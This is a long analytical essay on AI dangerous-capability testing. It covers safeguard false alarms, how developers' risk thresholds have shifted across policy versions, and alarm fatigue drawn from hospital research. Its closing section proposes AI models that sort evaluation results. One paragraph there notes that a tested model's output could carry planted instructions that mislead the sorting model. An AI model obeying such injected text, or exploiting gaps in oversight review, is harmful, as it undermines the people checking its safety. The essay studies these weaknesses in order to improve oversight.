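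Anthropic says the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 have a "wider safety margin" and will block some harmless requests. They produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they trigger more often than the safeguards on Opus 5, a less capable model.

All these figures measure the cost of releasing a model with safeguards, which is the cost of a false alarm only if the model didn't need them. If the response costs the same whether or not the alarm is true, the share of the total cost spent on harmless models is one minus the positive predictive value. For the invented test in the previous section, that share is 84% when 2% of models are dangerous and 3% when 80% are.

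Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards are mostly a response to a real danger. Without them, the model wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The test environment lacked some of the browser's defences, so these weren't complete attacks. But a model with this much skill could clearly help an attacker, and the lost points on Terminal-Bench seem worth accepting in order to release it to the public.

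The restrictions on research biology are a closer example of the harm a false alarm can do. If Anthropic was right that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, some drug researchers lost access because of a danger the model didn't pose. Some of the restriction may still be worthwhile, since a model below CB-2 could help a well-resourced attacker to a lesser degree. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the lost access was justified.

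Anthropic has also restricted help with AI research on a model it judged to be below the relevant threshold. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the system card about limiting the model's effectiveness on requests to develop frontier language models. At first, users had no way of knowing about the limits, which Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later apologised, made the limits visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined them. While the limits were hidden, a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model was weak or restricted, a harm that the 0.03% figure doesn't measure.

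The effect of a positive result depends on what the developer would have done without it, which is the kind of question Ganguli and colleagues used their comparison group to answer. Mythos 5.1 had four positives on its biology tests, but Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards it was already using on Fable 5, and would almost certainly have kept them for a stronger successor whatever the scores. The positives therefore probably caused very few extra blocks. The same results on the first model to need the safeguards could have caused nearly all of its blocks. An extra test can lead to many more blocks in one release and almost no more in the next, even if its false alarm rate stays the same.

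### Why safeguards stay, and what preparation saves

Developers narrow safeguards more often than they remove them. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85%. To do this, it rewrote the rules that separate harmless from dangerous requests, consulted experts, and retrained and retested the classifier. In September it reduced cyber interventions by about 60% per session for people using its coding tool. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that let the public use the model to find flaws in source code, though not to exploit them. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

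Removing a safeguard entirely is harder to justify. The next model is usually more capable, so a developer that removes a safeguard may need it again within months. If nobody misuses the model, the safeguard may have worked or may never have been necessary, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The people who decide to remove it would also take the blame for an attack, while false blocks are a small inconvenience to each of many users.

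Once safeguards exist, developers also have less reason to collect the evidence that would justify removing them. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the protections for that threshold are already in place. This is sensible for a single release, since the answer wouldn't change what the company does. But over many releases, a false alarm on an early model can lead to years of restrictions that nobody re-examines. A developer could guard against this by setting a date to review each safeguard and deciding in advance what evidence would justify relaxing it.

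The best argument for accepting some false alarms is that the work they cause may be useful later. In 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The company says its plan for these protections included real-time classifiers, stronger classifiers to look for jailbreaks afterwards, and exemptions for some users. A year later, it extended its existing classifiers to cover Fable 5.

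Even so, the new classifiers weren't precise when Fable 5 was ready. Anthropic could either block almost all biology or improve the classifiers first, which it estimates would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. It chose the broad block, so people who wanted help with coding or office work got the model at once and biologists waited. A developer with no classifiers would have had to delay the release for everyone or accept the risk.

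## How the line between safe and dangerous moves

Threshold drift is a change over time in what counts as a positive result, without a matching change in the danger. If a positive means months of work and blocked users, the people who decide what counts as one have a reason to count fewer. Developers may loosen the line once alarms become burdensome or routine, so that fewer results cross it and the test misses dangerous models more often. People may also tighten the line without noticing, by flagging milder cases when serious ones grow rare, which produces more false alarms.

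### Flagging milder cases when serious ones are rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked them whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other group, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The first group's judgements stayed the same.

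The shift persisted in later experiments, when Levari and colleagues warned students that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to judge consistently, and offered $10 to the five most consistent. The money seems to have only weakened it. The same thing happened with more complex judgements. When threatening faces became rare, students saw neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, people acting as an ethics committee rejected more of the ambiguous ones. The shift reversed when the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, with students calling fewer of the in-between dots blue.

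Most of these experiments were small; those on dots and faces had 21 to 91 students. Research on visual search has also found the opposite effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on tasks such as finding weapons in luggage scans. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average may be too high. The shift was larger when researchers told people after each trial whether they had been right.

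Feedback may explain the conflict. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that as targets become rare, people sorting ambiguous items flag more of them if they get no feedback, but fewer if they do. The increase without feedback may be weak in professional work. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Caruso and colleagues tested experts and novices on recognising cancerous blood cells and found that, without feedback, rarity did not significantly shift either group's judgement.

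People who grade dangerous capability tests seldom get feedback on whether a positive was right. Nobody has run such an experiment on them, but if they behave like the students, graders who see mostly harmless models will start to flag milder answers. But for the strongest models, the greater worry now is that graders may pass answers that would have alarmed them two years ago, because impressive answers about biology and hacking have become common.

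### Moving a medical cut-off

Committees also move lines on purpose. In 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the cut-off for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. This change alone raised the share of American adults counted as having the condition from about 32% to about 46%, an increase of some 31 million people.

The committee had new evidence, including a large trial in which fewer high-risk patients died when they were treated to a lower target. The new line also changed treatment less than diagnosis. The share of adults for whom the guidelines recommended drugs rose only from about 34% to 36%, because most of the newly diagnosed got advice on diet and exercise instead. The consequences of moving a line therefore depend heavily on the response it triggers, and a developer can change that response as well as the line.

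### Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has done both. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records nine versions of its rules for catastrophic risks, five of them from 2026. These are the main changes to the thresholds and the response:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Fixed safety levels, each with required safeguards, and a pause if the safeguards aren't ready |
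| 2.0 | October 2024 | An argument that the model is far enough from each threshold replaces tests specified in advance |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two thresholds for AI research instead of one, and a new one for weapons |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | One threshold for AI research again, no commitment to pause, regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel weapons |
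| 3.4 | July 2026 | New threshold for AI research |

Some early rules changed after Anthropic had failed to meet them. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had also not designed its tests in one area to provide the required safety margin, equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that the short interval had forced teams to put frequency ahead of quality, and that the science of testing could not support such a precise margin. Both reasons are plausible, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether Anthropic changed the rules for those reasons or merely because they were inconvenient.

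Version 3.0 made the largest change to the response. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund describe two reasons for it. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It also saw that the old rules gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. The new version kept the safeguards already in place but turned the most demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

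### Old and new wording

The wording of two thresholds shows how far the lines have moved. The middle column comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| | March 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Lower level: a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Higher level: it can dramatically speed up AI progress. | A model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to accelerate further. |
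| Novel weapons | A model could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. | A model could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. | A model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, for a weapon at least as damaging as COVID-19. |

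On May 26, 2026, Anthropic made its threshold for novel weapons easier to meet in one way and harder in another. A weapon as damaging as COVID-19 is now enough, whereas previously it had to be far worse. But significant help no longer counts unless the model can replace a rare specialist. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts this as the main scenario but worries about looking at only one route to a weapon. Shortly after the change, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it judged to fall short of the new threshold. It hasn't said whether Mythos 5 would also have fallen short under the earlier wording from February.

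The biggest loosening for AI research came in February, when Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold. Two weeks earlier, it had written that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Losing this requirement mattered less in practice because Anthropic had already promised reports on sabotage risk for its strongest new models.

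Anthropic's February wording could have meant doubling either the productivity of researchers or the rate of AI progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress, which is harder to double. If effective computing power grows ninefold in a normal year, it has to grow 81-fold in a year of doubled progress. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Both changes delay the point at which the threshold is met, though counting acceleration that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed can bring that point forward.

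### How judgement takes over from tests

When models saturate a test, the score that counts as dangerous often stays the same, and every new model crosses it. The developer can raise the threshold, discount the result or find a harder test. A new test has no track record, so its threshold is partly a guess. Evaluators who choose the threshold after seeing the first scores can set it above or below those scores as they choose. If the old and new tests give different results, somebody has to decide which to rely on.

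Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a test of speeding up low-level computer code, according to SmarterX, an AI education company. This exceeded the line of 300-fold, which stood for 40 hours of human work. Most of Anthropic's other tests of autonomy had saturated too. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to decide whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of them thought it could.

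In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with this survey. The most reassuring answer to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which would be alarming. The survey's introduction told staff that their answers would help rule the higher safety level in or out, and a table heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" soon.

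Five of the 16 did not choose the reassuring answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. It did not similarly check whether any of the other 11 had made the opposite mistake, so the follow-up could only reduce the number of positives. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count, and saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-up summaries it received.

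Staff may also be poor judges of such questions. The 16 staff members reported productivity gains of between 30% and 700%. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 19% slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge the size of the effect.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. So Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the company's evidence didn't establish it. A method this weak might have led to the same conclusion about a more dangerous model.

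### The threshold Anthropic decided it had met

By August, the question was whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. The company reported an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to an unredacted version of the company's report, used its figures to calculate a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

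The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. A numerical threshold is also useful only if people agree on how to measure it, including which baseline to use. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The policy instead compares progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.

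On November 9, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day, it announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. This is evidence against the view that developers always move a line to avoid crossing it. Version 3.0 may have made an honest admission easier by weakening the response, since crossing the threshold no longer implies a pause. Outsiders still can't check the decision because, as Zinner found, the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects.

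### OpenAI's revision and the shortage of numbers

OpenAI has also changed where it draws the line. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the low and medium grades and moved persuasion out of the framework, leaving it to other policies. It also said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's earlier rules had a similar escape clause in a footnote.

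OpenAI and Anthropic set very different thresholds for automated AI research. One of OpenAI's 2025 criteria for the critical level was a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. The measures are not identical, but a company whose pace had tripled could be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's.

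Most thresholds have no such number. Of the four in Anthropic's July policy, only the one for automated research includes a quantity for measuring progress. Footnotes to the novel weapons threshold suggest that the rare specialists number in the hundreds and that the team has millions of dollars, but these figures describe the scenario, not the model. The threshold for known weapons depends on the words "significantly help". The individual tests do have numerical cutoffs, but crossing them doesn't settle whether a model has reached the threshold, as Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 and CB-2 showed.

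### Learning or drift

Early thresholds were often badly drawn, and the people who drew them said at the time that they would change. Anthropic's first policy would have required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, the company decided that these abilities, at the level it had described, didn't justify the safeguards and should lead to further testing instead. It also found that tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers or be too cautious. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published with the February rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, although many people thought it was binding itself. Williams and Freund at first worried about losing the pause commitment, but came to prefer openness about what the company would really do over a promise it would probably break.

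Mowshowitz accepts that developers must be able to relax their rules, since otherwise nobody could risk writing strict ones, but he objects to how easily they do it. If a model crosses a line but seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the line or find another way to ignore the result. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but below the line, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. He would still like developers to honour a threshold when they think a result shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to discount it. This would mean accepting some false alarms to keep the rule credible.

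Outsiders can check how a line changed, even if they can't know the developer's motives. One safeguard is to set the line before testing and specify what evidence would override it. Anthropic does this for some individual tests, but it says in its policy that it can't yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations it will use to decide whether a whole threshold has been reached.

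Publishing dated reasons for changes also helps, and Anthropic does this well. It publishes old versions of its policy and a log of changes, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the thresholds revised since the previous report. For example, according to the log, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security had to withstand on May 14, 2025. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard. Anthropic's reason for the change was that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. But Mowshowitz worries about this kind of timing, and readers can spot it only because the log has dates.

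The most informative check would be to rescore old models under the new rules. The blood pressure figures come from applying both cut-offs to the same people, which separates the effect of the new line from any change in their health. If a developer's old line flagged six of its last ten models and the new line flags three, reviewers could look closely at the three that changed status. If laboratory trials or months of use with few safeguards suggest that those models were harmless, the developer has probably learned something. If the only new fact is that the safeguards were expensive, the line has drifted. Rescoring would take little work where the developer has kept the original results. Graders could also rescore some old answers, undated and mixed in with new ones, to check whether their own standards have changed.

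### Whether larger batteries cause drift

More tests give people more opportunities to explain a result away. They also produce more false alarms on a harmless model, so some results will conflict with others. The developer can then choose which tests to believe, and a developer eager to release the model will find it easier to doubt the positives. Once staff have dismissed a positive for one model, it is also easier to dismiss for the next.

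The history of Anthropic's policy suggests that this is not the main cause. The company revised its threshold for AI research three times in 2026, while it was relying on fewer automated tests in that area because models had saturated them. Rapidly improving models can explain most of the pattern, because they saturate tests, create a need for new ones and expose badly written thresholds at the same time. The burden of the response would also give a developer a reason to move the line, even if the battery had only one test. To separate these causes, someone would have to compare developers with similar models but batteries of different sizes, and nobody has done so.

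Adding more tests probably makes the line between safe and dangerous drift faster when the developer has no rule for handling mixed results. If the developer writes such a rule before testing and follows it, an extra test can still raise a false alarm, but it doesn't give the developer any more freedom to choose which result counts.

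## What many alarms do to the people who must respond

Even a clear rule for mixed results works only if people read each result, notice when it matters and act on it. Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms by people who have seen many that needed no action. False alarms accumulate as a developer adds tests, which could make the people reading the results less likely to act on a true positive. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where monitors sound all day and researchers can time nurses' responses.

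### Why people respond less

In psychology experiments, people who hear many false alarms quickly learn to respond slowly or not at all. One explanation is probability matching, in which people respond to about the same share of alarms as have proved real. Suppose 10% of alarms are real and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. Someone who answers 10% of the alarms will miss 90% of the emergencies. It would be better to answer either every alarm or none, depending on how much worse a missed emergency is than the trouble of checking.

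Attention is also limited. A nurse can't check two alarms at once, and has other work to do for every patient.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 461 patients in five adult intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most only displayed a message, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. One patient with weak heart signals produced 45% of these alarms, so the rate for a typical patient may be quite different.

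Accuracy varied greatly by type of alarm. Alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, were correct 68% of the time, while alarms for one kind of slow heart rhythm were correct only 3% of the time. A nurse who judged every alarm by the average accuracy would badly underestimate how often the fibrillation alarm is correct.

Even when an alarm was true, the patient seldom needed treatment. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, were true. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, so nurses couldn't safely ignore the alarm, even though it rarely meant a patient needed treatment.

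Some of the noise came from badly chosen settings. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The alarm for a fast heart rate was set at 130 beats a minute, and the patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised that limit to 150 and silenced the alarm for the irregular heartbeat, which the staff already knew about.

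### How much slower nurses become

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 40 children and their 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. They counted an alarm as needing action if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Only 12.9% of alarms in intensive care and 1.0% on a general ward needed action.

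The researchers then timed responses to potentially critical alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room. They grouped the response times by how many alarms needing no action the same child had set off in the previous two hours.

| Earlier alarms needing no action | Half answered within | 90% answered within | Modelled response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 2.8 min |
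| Intensive care, 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward, 0–29 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min | 7.7 min |
| Ward, 30–79 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min | 11.5 min |
| Ward, 80 or more | 8.3 min | 63.8 min | 15.6 min |

On the ward, nurses' median response time stayed about the same however many alarms had come before, but their slowest responses got slower. After 80 or more useless alarms, one alarm in ten went unanswered for over an hour.

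The study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or the severity of the children's illness. A child who sets off many alarms may have a busier nurse, who would be slow to respond anyway. In intensive care, the group with the most alarms contained only 27 responses, and its difference from the middle group was not statistically significant.

### Reminders that doctors reject

Written alerts are closer to AI test results, because the reader has to understand what they mean. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. Over three and a half years, they received a total of about 1.27 million computer reminders of recommended care, such as overdue vaccines. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders they received.

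Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that the clinician would accept any given one. If the extra reminders caused this drop, patients could receive less of the recommended care overall as reminders are added. A clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit acts on an average of 0.6 per visit. With six reminders, the acceptance rate would fall to about 7%, and the clinician would act on about 0.4 per visit.

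About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. When the share of these repeats was five percentage points higher, acceptance was 10% lower. Clinicians who had rejected a reminder the first time rejected its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it.

These are comparisons between clinicians, not an experiment, so those who got more reminders may also have had sicker patients and more urgent things to discuss. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of illnesses but had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

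### Fatigue, overload and reasonable doubt

People may respond less to an alarm because they have grown used to it, even though it is as reliable as ever. This is fatigue in the narrow sense, and a new sound or wording might help. They may instead have too much to deal with at once, in which case they need fewer alarms or more staff. Or they may have learned that the alarm is usually wrong, in which case probably only a more accurate alarm will change their minds.

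Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found little sign of fatigue in the narrow sense. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a reminder about flu vaccination, and by late in the season patients may already have been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to settle the matter, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which response to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

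How many patients and visits a clinician had each year made no difference either, which is evidence against general overwork as the cause. The results fit better with overload during the visit, combined with doubt about reminders that contained nothing new. But nobody checked which of the roughly one million reminders were useful, so some of the rejections were probably correct.

In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant described doubt without fatigue, saying of a hospital's poor alerts that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

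All of these causes probably operate together on a busy ward. In a second video study by Bonafide and colleagues, published in 2017, nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond, and fewer than 1% of alarms needed action, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that response times depended on how ill the child was, how many patients each nurse had, and how long the nurse had been working. The effect of illness suggests nurses were using judgement, and the effects of staffing and hours suggest they were also overloaded and tired.

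### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

Hospitals have removed many alarms without visible harm to patients. Philips (2026) summarises a study by Pater, Sosa and colleagues in which a children's hospital cut alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day. Emergency calls and transfers to intensive care didn't change. A separate Philips (2026) summary describes a study in which monitors sounded some alarms only under certain conditions. Alarms fell by 75% in one unit and 82% in another, again with no increase in emergencies. Philips sells patient monitors, so it has a commercial interest in such results.

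Another approach is to stop monitoring patients who don't need it. Schondelmeyer, Bettencourt and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of an Educational Outreach and Audit and Feedback Program*, worked with six hospitals that were monitoring the blood oxygen of infants with a common chest infection. Guidelines advise against continuous monitoring once an infant no longer needs extra oxygen. Staff received training and regular figures on their performance, and the share of these infants on continuous monitors fell from 53% to 23%. The researchers found no harm attributable to the change.

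That comparison was with the previous winter, so other changes could have contributed. The trial also covered only 709 admissions. Even if all of those infants had come off a monitor, finding no harm would rule out only a rate of harm above about 1 in 240.

Reviews are more cautious about alarm reduction in general. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) examined nine intensive care studies. In one, fitting the alarm limits to each patient cut useless alarms by up to 43%, but in another, total alarms increased. Few of the studies measured what happened to patients. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) found little direct evidence on whether staff became better at noticing emergencies.

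Veeva's *Impact of an alarm management protocol on noise pollution and patient safety* describes a randomised trial with 514 participants that should give a better answer. The trial compares a restrictive alarm policy with leaving the settings to each nurse. According to its entry on Syfrah, researchers will measure how long patients spend with dangerous heart rates, blood pressure or oxygen levels, and how quickly staff respond.

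Hospitals can also try to force a response, but this has its own risks. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions an alert that came close to blocking doctors' orders and led to clinically important delays in treatment. Similarly, if any positive test result halted a model's release, nobody could ignore one, but every false alarm would delay the release.

### Who reads AI test results

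A developer's safety staff read the results first, then the managers who decide on release. Outside evaluators, government institutes, competitors and a few independent writers read what the company publishes or shares with them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that researchers at AI companies study other companies' system cards and risk reports to learn how they handle practical problems, though these documents often lack the detail the researchers need.

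Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the company publishes one every three to six months. At two or three minutes a page, the report takes six to nine hours to read. Anthropic made one important change by removing a single word, raising the risk of its models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" in February to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE reported the change the same day, but a reader comparing several companies' reports close to a release deadline could more easily miss one like it.

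Cotra wants companies to publish far more evidence, so that outsiders can form their own views instead of trusting the companies' judgement. The extra material need not add to the burden if people can consult it when they have a question. Readers become overloaded when every new item requires a response, or when the few that need one are hard to find among the rest.

AI developers receive far fewer serious warnings from outside than nurses do from monitors. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that institutes, academics and evaluators published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings in those reports, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. In Drew's study, one intensive care bed produced more than 179 audible alarms in an average day.

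Staff who check the records of test runs are therefore more likely than managers to develop something like a nurse's alarm fatigue, because automated tools can flag many suspicious successes in a single evaluation. Managers may be more like the clinicians who repeatedly saw the same reminder. A saturated test flags every new model, so managers may stop examining the usual explanation. Their doubt about that test is reasonable, but it becomes dangerous if they extend it to a better test in the same battery or if the explanation no longer holds for the newest model.

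### Whether companies act on outside findings

The Belfer Center researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 significant-risk findings (86%). They counted a response only if the company took a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and publicly linked it to the finding. They could trace some effect on government or other policy for 40 of 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

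This is worrying, but it is weak evidence of alarm fatigue. A company may fix a problem without announcing it or crediting the evaluator. It may have already known about the problem, or have good reasons to think the risk is small. It may also have ignored the finding because a fix would be expensive, which could happen even with the first finding it received. If alarm fatigue were the main cause, companies that received many findings in a short time should have responded to a smaller share of them than companies that received few.

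The figures also don't measure how quickly people respond. Bonafide and colleagues knew when each alarm went off, when a nurse arrived and whether the alarm had needed action. No one seems to have made comparable measurements of how people respond to AI evaluation findings, so alarm fatigue among them remains a plausible guess.

### A study that would measure it

*Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* describes a hospital simulation that researchers could adapt. Each nurse received 30 alarms in 90 minutes, and only three of the alarms were important. The study's researchers had planned the events, so they knew which alarms deserved a response.

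Researchers could prepare sets of evaluation results for invented AI models, with one serious finding among the harmless positives in each set. Reviewers from developers and government institutes would read each set under a time limit and recommend what to do. The researchers would randomly and independently vary how much material a set contained and how often the positives in earlier sets had turned out to be real.

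If reviewers missed more in long sets of results, that would be evidence of overload. If they missed more after a run of false alarms, they would be discounting the results, and the researchers could check whether they also discounted a kind of test that had always been right. If they missed more as the day went on, while the length of the sets and the reliability of the tests stayed the same, that would suggest fatigue.

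The study could be fairly small. Suppose reviewers normally catch 80% of the hidden findings and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. They would need about 82 readings in each group, or 164 in total, which 21 reviewers could provide by reading eight sets each. They would actually need somewhat more readings than this, because one person's readings tend to resemble each other. The same readings could test both length and reliability.

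People may be more careful when they know they are in a study, and four of Bonafide's 36 nurses said this was true of them. So a developer could hide a few invented findings in its ordinary reviews, with its staff's general consent, as long as someone removed them before any release decision. It could also record when staff first opened each real positive, when they decided what to do, and when they did it. It should report the slowest tenth of responses as well as the typical response, because the delays on the hospital ward appeared in the slowest tenth.

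### Letting AI read the results

AI could solve much of this problem. A model can read a 186-page report in minutes, compare it with the previous one and list every changed conclusion, and it doesn't get tired. Evaluators already seem to use models for some of this reading, since Cotra mentions that METR didn't publish the prompts used in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

Hospitals have tried similar filters. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* reviews 69 publications and finds strong evidence that software can help. But most of the publications dealt with technical errors, such as a loose sensor, and fewer with alarms that are correct but need no action. Li, Yue and Nie (2024) agree that such filters reduce alarms, but are unsure by how much and say the accuracy of the remaining alarms still needs confirmation. Sorting AI test results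 is closer to the harder problem of filtering out correct alarms that need no action, because the question is often whether a real ability matters.

A sorting model has to miss few serious findings, but it needn't be perfect. Suppose tired readers catch 60% of the serious findings in a full pile of results. If a model passes on 95% of the serious findings in a much shorter pile, the readers will catch more in total as long as they spot more than about 63% of the serious findings they receive (0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.63).

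Proving that the model misses fewer than 1% of serious findings would take 299 examples without a miss, just as ruling out a 1% success rate on a dangerous task takes 299 failed attempts. The Belfer Center researchers counted only 179 significant-risk findings in three and a half years, so the evaluator would have to invent most of the examples, and real findings might be harder to spot than invented ones.

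*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes software that uses each doctor's responses to alerts to learn which ones to suppress. A sorting model trained this way would learn people's mistakes along with their good judgement. If managers had wrongly dismissed a certain kind of positive for years, the model would stop showing it to them. Developers should train it on cases where later evidence showed whether the danger was real, although few such cases exist.

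A sorting model may also share the weaknesses of the model under test, especially if both come from the same company. It might miss the danger in a plan for the same reason the tested model did. The run records also contain text written by the tested model, which could include instructions that mislead the sorter. Using a sorter from another developer would reduce the risk of shared weaknesses, but it would give a competitor's model access to confidential and sometimes dangerous material.

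Different people also miss different things, so a second reader may catch what the first overlooked, but copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake in every report. A developer could guard against this by having the model rank the results without deleting any, and having people read a random sample of those it ranked lowest. If 2% of the low-ranked results were serious, a sample of 150 would contain at least one serious result about 95% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95), though the readers would still have to recognize it as serious.

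## How to combine several tests into one decision

A developer can run every test and still reduce the number of alarms its staff must handle by changing the rule that combines the results into a decision.

### Counting the positives

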